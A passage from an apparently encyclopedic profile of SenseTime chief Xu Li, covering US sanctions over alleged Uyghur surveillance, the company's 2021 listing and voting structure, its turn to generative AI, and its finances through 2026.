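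From 9 October, exporters needed a licence to send SenseTime anything covered by US export rules, and for most goods the department would refuse one by default. This potentially affected the graphics processors that Xu's strategy depended on. It did not stop Americans from investing in the company.

SenseTime (2019) responded that it was "deeply disappointed", obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of ethics for AI. The blacklisted companies generally played down the immediate effect on their business, according to *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020), SenseTime denied any involvement in "the so-called repression in Xinjiang" and said its technology had never served any unethical practice.

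The company issued these statements without Xu Li's name on them. Bloomberg's *Chinese Companies Are Scrambling to Survive Trump's Blacklist* (2019) reported that another founder, Xu Bing, was in New York promoting cooperation on AI when he heard the news.

### The investment ban of 2021

The second American measure came on 10 December 2021, three days after SenseTime published its prospectus. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in a press release, *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, that it had put SenseTime Group Limited on a list of companies whose traded shares and other securities Americans may not buy or sell.

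This time the Treasury specifically alleged that a subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". In patent applications, the subsidiary had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

Patent applications are better evidence than the general wording of 2019 because they are the company's own documents. But they show what a company says its invention can do, not where anyone has used it. The press release also described a police computer system in Xinjiang that tracked millions of Uyghurs, but did not identify SenseTime as its builder or supplier. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded.

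### The listing

SenseTime had planned to sell 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each and to start trading on 17 December. At the top price, the sale would have raised about US$768 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses*.

On 13 December, SenseTime postponed the sale in an announcement under Xu's name. The company gave the American measure as the reason, without arguing about the allegation. It would refund everyone who had applied for shares and give the interest to charity.

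A week later, SenseTime tried again with a *Supplemental Prospectus*. Its American lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, had concluded that the ban applied only to the entity the Treasury had named, SenseTime Group Limited, a Hong Kong subsidiary with no traded shares. The company going public was its Cayman Islands parent, SenseTime Group Inc., so on their reading Americans could lawfully buy the new shares. SenseTime still excluded them from the offering because the rules might change, and warned that the ban could reduce both demand for the shares and their price.

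SenseTime kept the same price range, but two underwriters left. Some cornerstone investors, who promise in advance to buy a fixed amount, also dropped out, while others joined. The cornerstone investors now committed about US$512 million, enough to buy roughly two thirds of the shares on offer.

Trading began in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021, 13 days late. The final price was HK$3.85, at the bottom of the range, and the sale raised about HK$5.78 billion (US$740 million) before costs. This was only about 3.5% below the planned maximum, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary investors thought because so much of the money had been promised in advance. The price valued the company at about US$16 billion.

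### Xu's votes and Tang's

The new shareholders received little say in the company. Their Class B shares carry one vote each on most resolutions, while Class A shares, which only the four founders held, carry ten. SenseTime's *Share Capital* gives the founders' holdings immediately after the listing, not counting any extra shares that the underwriters could buy.

| Holder | Class A, million | Class B, million | Share of company | Share of votes |
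|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou | 6,906 | 1,892 | 26.43% | 70.22% |
| Xu Li | 286 | 565 | 2.56% | 3.39% |
| Wang Xiaogang | 232 | 302 | 1.61% | 2.60% |
| Xu Bing | 104 | 252 | 1.07% | 1.28% |

Xu had about 3.43 billion of the roughly 101 billion votes, 2.86 billion from his Class A shares and 0.57 billion from his Class B shares. Tang had almost 21 times as many.

Every share carries one vote, whatever its class, on changes to the company's constitution, changes to the rights of a class of shares, the choice of independent directors, the choice of auditor, and winding up the company. On these subjects, Tang's share of the votes fell to 26.43%, according to SenseTime's *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*. Xu's seat on the board was not among the exceptions, so until Tang died in 2023, he alone could in principle have voted Xu off the board, even though Xu was chairman and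 chief executive.

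## Chairman and CEO since the listing, 2022 to 2026

Since going public, SenseTime has turned from face recognition to generative AI, with Xu in charge throughout. Since Tang Xiao'ou's death in 2023, no single shareholder has had enough votes to remove Xu.

### His posts

Xu is SenseTime's co-founder, executive chairman, executive director and chief executive officer. SenseTime's board page describes him as mainly responsible for "vision strategy, business development and daily operations", and the company described his role in similar terms at the listing. SenseTime (2026) published a profit forecast on 16 August under his name as executive chairman and chief executive, and nothing since then suggests that his role has changed.

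Hong Kong's governance code expects listed companies to give the jobs of chairman and CEO to different people. According to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*, the board believes that having one person do both makes planning more consistent and decisions faster, and it will consider splitting the roles "at a time when it is appropriate". Of the board's nine members, four are executives who work under Xu and three are independent.

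Xu also sits on the committee that sets directors' pay, with two of the independent directors. In 2025 the committee approved share awards for all five executive directors. At the end of that year, Xu was due to receive 600 million shares under the award scheme. At the mid-August 2026 price of about HK$1.50, they would be worth about HK$900 million.

### Tang's shares and Xu's votes

Tang died on 15 December 2023, aged 55. SenseTime's *Passing of the Controlling Shareholder and Executive Director* (2023) gave the cause only as "health issues". On the next trading day the shares fell by as much as 18.25% to a record low, according to RTHK's *SenseTime shares take a hit after founder's death* (2023), and closed about 11% down. Bamboo Works reported that the company expected no serious harm to its daily business because Xu and the other directors would continue to lead it. This was plausible,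 since Xu had been running daily operations for years.

Tang's death changed the balance of votes much more. SenseTime's *Cessation of the Weighted Voting Rights of the Class A Shares* confirmed that his 6.9 billion Class A shares had lost their extra votes. They became ordinary Class B shares with one vote each. After the conversion, Class B shares carried about 84.25% of all votes, according to a company announcement that Longport reposted. Xu's share of the votes rose from 3.4% at the listing to almost 9%, although he had bought hardly any shares.

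Tang held his shares through a company, Amind, which still owns them and now belongs entirely to Dr Yang Qiumei. The table lists the three largest holdings disclosed for 31 December 2025, excluding unvested awards. Yang's share of the votes is calculated from the number of shares.

| Holder | Shares, million | Share of company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Qiumei | 6,906 | 17.1% | 15.3% |
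| Xu Li | 857 | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Wang Xiaogang | 534 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Yang has twice as many votes as Xu, and more than Xu and Wang together, but far fewer than she would need to dismiss him on her own. Xu is therefore safer than he was under Tang, though he would need the support of many other shareholders in a contested vote.

His extra votes also depend on his board seat. If he left the board, his Class A shares would carry one vote each and his share of the votes would fall to about 2%. Xu Bing lost his extra votes this way when he stepped down as a director in June 2025, so Xu Li and Wang are the only people who still have any.

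Xu Li owned 851 million shares at the listing and 857 million four years later. He and the other founders had promised not to sell any for two years from 30 December 2022, and he evidently kept his after the promise expired. But SenseTime has kept issuing new shares, including 3.4 billion in 2025, which has reduced existing shareholders' percentages. The company data site Simply Wall St lists an offering of another 1.7 billion in April 2026, which would reduce Xu's share of the votes to about 7.35%.

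### From recognising pictures to making them

A face recognition program gives a short answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person, while a generative model produces something new. A language model, for example, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token to fit those before it. Both kinds of program are large neural networks that need many fast processors for training. SenseTime already had the processors, along with the training software that Xu had defended in 2018 as worth its cost.

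In 2023, SenseTime launched its SenseNova family of large models and helped release InternLM, a language model with more than 100 billion parameters. SenseNova V6, released in April 2025, handled both text and images.

Most such models combine separate parts. One network turns a picture into lists of numbers, a connector translates these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model does the reasoning. In December 2025, SenseTime released a design called NEO, which processes words and pictures together in one network from the start. The company claims that NEO matches models of similar size with a tenth of the training data and computing power. SenseNova U1, released in April 2026, uses a later version of the design to understand and generate pictures.

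The newest models are meant to work as agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks on their own. In a business update of 18 November, SenseTime (2026) said SenseNova 6.8 Flash could complete office tasks with hundreds of steps. It also reported that its image model U1 Pro ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on DesignArena, a public leaderboard. The company chose which results to publish, and it mostly compared its agents with rivals' small, cheap "Flash" models. The results therefore suggest that SenseTime is competitive in image models and small models, but they are poor evidence of how it compares with the strongest models.

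### Xu's reasons

Xu has given technical and commercial reasons for this strategy. His technical reason, given in his chairman's statement for 2025, is that combining knowledge from text, images and other media is an efficient way to overcome the current limits of machine intelligence. This approach also suits a company with ten years of experience in computer vision.

He explained the commercial reason when SenseTime released its results for the first half of 2026, describing a framework of "one model system, one Token Factory, and one Agent Harness" (SenseTime, 2026). The Token Factory is the company's computing business, which runs models and charges for their output. The Agent Harness is software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and check its own work. Xu said the three together allow SenseTime to "move beyond pure price competition" and bring in more recurring revenue.

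He already had this concern in 2018, when he complained about Chinese customers' bargaining. But he gave these reasons well after the turn had begun, so they may not be quite the ones that led him to it in 2023.

### The computing business

SenseTime opened a large data centre in Lingang, Shanghai, in early 2022. Its computing platform, SenseCore, now sells computing power and access to models to other companies, including four outside developers of large models. In August 2026 the company was operating 48,000 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). SenseCore processed about 2.4 trillion tokens a day in July and 6 trillion in October. Use grew quickly, but income may have grown much more slowly because the price of a token varies widely.

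The two affiliated companies behind the Lingang centre accounted for 1.85 billion yuan of the group's revenue in 2025, or 37%. SenseTime counts SenseCore as part of generative AI, so much of its generative AI revenue is probably payment for computing rather than for SenseNova or the apps built on it.

Computing is also a less profitable business than software, which costs little to copy. SenseTime's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, fell from 70% in 2021 to 41% in 2025, then rose to 43.4% in the first nine months of 2026. The rise fits Xu's hope of escaping price competition, but the margin is still far below its level in the face recognition years.

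### Spun-off units

Under a plan called "1+X", SenseTime has separated its main business, generative AI and computer vision (the "1"), from a group of smaller businesses (the "X"). The smaller businesses have included health care and retail, and they are supposed to find their own investors. *SenseTime Reports Strong H1 2025 Results, Generative AI Drives Growth*, by zhangxinyue (2025), treated this reorganisation and the growth of generative AI as the two main themes of that half-year.

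The chip unit has done especially well with investors. TechNode's *SenseTime spinout Sunrise reportedly raises RMB2 billion at RMB20 billion valuation* (2026) put its value at more than a third of SenseTime's stock market value that month. Wang Xiaogang became chairman of another related company, Ace Robotics, which develops robot software with SenseTime.

When SenseTime gives up control of such a unit, the group's accounts no longer include the unit's sales and costs. SenseTime may record a gain on the disposal. If it keeps a stake, changes in the stake's value or a share of the unit's losses can still affect its results. This makes the recent accounts harder to interpret.

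### Five years of losses

SenseTime lost money in each of its first five financial years since 2021, about 35.9 billion yuan in total.

| Year | Revenue, billion yuan | Loss under IFRS, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.70 | 17.18 |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 6.09 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 6.49 |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 4.31 |
| 2025 | 5.01 | 1.78 |

Much of the 2021 loss was probably a non-cash charge from the accounting for preferred shares, as in 2020. The business itself did worse over the next two years. Revenue fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023 and did not pass its 2021 level until 2025.

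In 2025 SenseTime also raised about HK$5.6 billion by selling new shares. In the second half of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used, for the first time since the listing.

### The first profit

In the first half of 2026, SenseTime reported a profit for the first time as a public company. Revenue rose 23.4% from a year earlier to 2.91 billion yuan, including 2.33 billion from generative AI and 0.50 billion from computer vision. The IFRS profit was 617 million yuan, but the company's "adjusted" figure was still a loss of 386 million.

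SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows how to get from one to the other.

| Item | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| IFRS profit | 617.3 |
| Remove unrealised gains on investments | −4,446.3 |
| Add back the part owed to outside investors in its funds | +3,197.6 |
| Add back the cost of paying staff in shares | +225.4 |
| Add back losses on a subsidiary's preferred shares | +20.1 |
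| Adjusted loss | −385.9 |

The result depended on investment gains. Several companies in which SenseTime owned stakes had gone public, and the value of its investments rose by 4.4 billion yuan. Most of the gain belonged to other investors in SenseTime's funds, but SenseTime's own share was 1.25 billion yuan. It had not sold these investments, so the gain could shrink or disappear if prices fell.

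The adjusted figure still includes a gain of 521 million yuan from disposing of subsidiaries. Without that gain, the adjusted loss would have been about 907 million yuan.

SenseTime's gross profit was 1.34 billion yuan less than its spending on research, sales and administration in the first half of 2026, compared with 2.08 billion a year earlier. This comparison leaves out gains of every kind. The shortfall shrank by 36%, a real improvement but much less than the 67% reduction in the adjusted loss.

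About 40% of this improvement came from higher gross profit. Nearly all the rest came from lower research spending, mainly on staff, and lower administrative costs. Some of the costs may have moved out of the accounts along with spun-off units. SenseTime's share of losses at companies it partly owns rose from 13 million to 270 million yuan. With these losses included, the improvement is only about 23%.

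For the first nine months of 2026, SenseTime reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan, up 30.4%. This implies third-quarter revenue of about 0.88 billion yuan, some 60% more than a year earlier. Generative AI revenue more than doubled in the quarter. The update doesn't include a profit or loss figure, so it doesn't show whether the business is any closer to a profit without investment gains.

### Doubts about the company

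In late 2023 Grizzly Research, a short-seller, accused SenseTime of inflating its revenue. SenseTime denied this, according to Fortune (2023). Short-sellers make money when a share price falls, so Grizzly had an interest in being believed, and SenseTime had an interest in denying the accusation.

SenseTime collected 4.87 billion yuan from customers in 2025, close to its revenue of 5.01 billion, though part of the money was for older bills. The time it needed to turn spending back into cash fell from 228 days to 129. These figures are somewhat reassuring about 2025, but they cannot prove or disprove an accusation about earlier years.

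Fortune also pointed to slower growth, stronger competition and American restrictions on capital and chips. Growth has since returned, though it depends on relatively few customers. The largest accounted for 19% of revenue in 2025, and the top five accounted for 39%.

Investors were cautious about the 2026 profit. Bamboo Works (2026) reported that the shares opened 7% higher at HK$1.505 after the August forecast, but were still 50% below their highest price of the previous year. They were also about 60% below the listing price of HK$3.85. SenseTime acknowledged that investment gains had contributed to the profit but also credited smaller losses in its main business, and the accounts support both points.

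Some of the company's user numbers are hard to reconcile. According to the annual report, its office assistant Raccoon had served over 15 million individual users, but in his message in SenseTime's *2025 Sustainability Report*, which covers the same year, Xu cited "over three million users". Perhaps the larger number includes everyone who ever tried the product.

### Public statements

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where SenseTime was launching U1 Pro, Xu said that a good AI product should extend what people can do and help them grow. He said it should give people new abilities instead of replacing them, and leave its users better off without making them dependent on it. 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported his remarks in *商汤科技董事长兼CEO徐立：好的AI产品既扩展人的能力 更促进成长* ("SenseTime chairman and CEO Xu Li: Good AI products extend people's abilities and also promote growth", 2026).

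This standard is more demanding than the one he proposed at Wuzhen in 2016, which only required a machine to do a job better than a person. It is also harder to apply, because counting a program's errors is much more straightforward than measuring whether an office assistant has helped its users grow or merely made them rely on it.

At the same conference's main forum, Xu said that AI might take over some routine jobs, especially those that mainly involve passing information from one computer system to another. He also expected it to create many new occupations and kinds of company. He cited a World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs may disappear by 2030 while 170 million new ones appear. That forecast also covers other causes, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy, so it only weakly supports a claim about AI alone.

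Xu is optimistic about chips in his chairman's statement for 2025. He claims that, despite "chip process constraints", SenseTime used Chinese hardware to outperform leading foreign chips in a video-generation system. He doesn't name the foreign chips or give the test results in the statement. The company works with more than a dozen Chinese chip suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, which should make it less vulnerable to American export rules.

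In a signed message in SenseTime's sustainability report, published in April 2026, Xu wrote that the company reviews the ethics of its products from start to finish and trains its staff, to help AI develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable direction". On regulation, he mentioned only that the company takes part in global discussions of AI governance. He did not say in the message which uses of AI, if any, SenseTime would refuse to support, although the American accusations about surveillance had raised that question.

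SenseTime calls its ethics policy "balanced development". A United Nations guide to AI strategies cited the company's code of ethics in June 2021, and in 2023 the company introduced SenseTrust, a governance platform for generative AI.

SenseTime also says it aims to develop general AI, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. In its 2026 interim results, the company set a long-term goal of "Physical AGI", which would understand three-dimensional space and the laws of physics, predict changes in its surroundings and act on them. Xu's board approved the report, but the wording is the company's and not a personal forecast by Xu.
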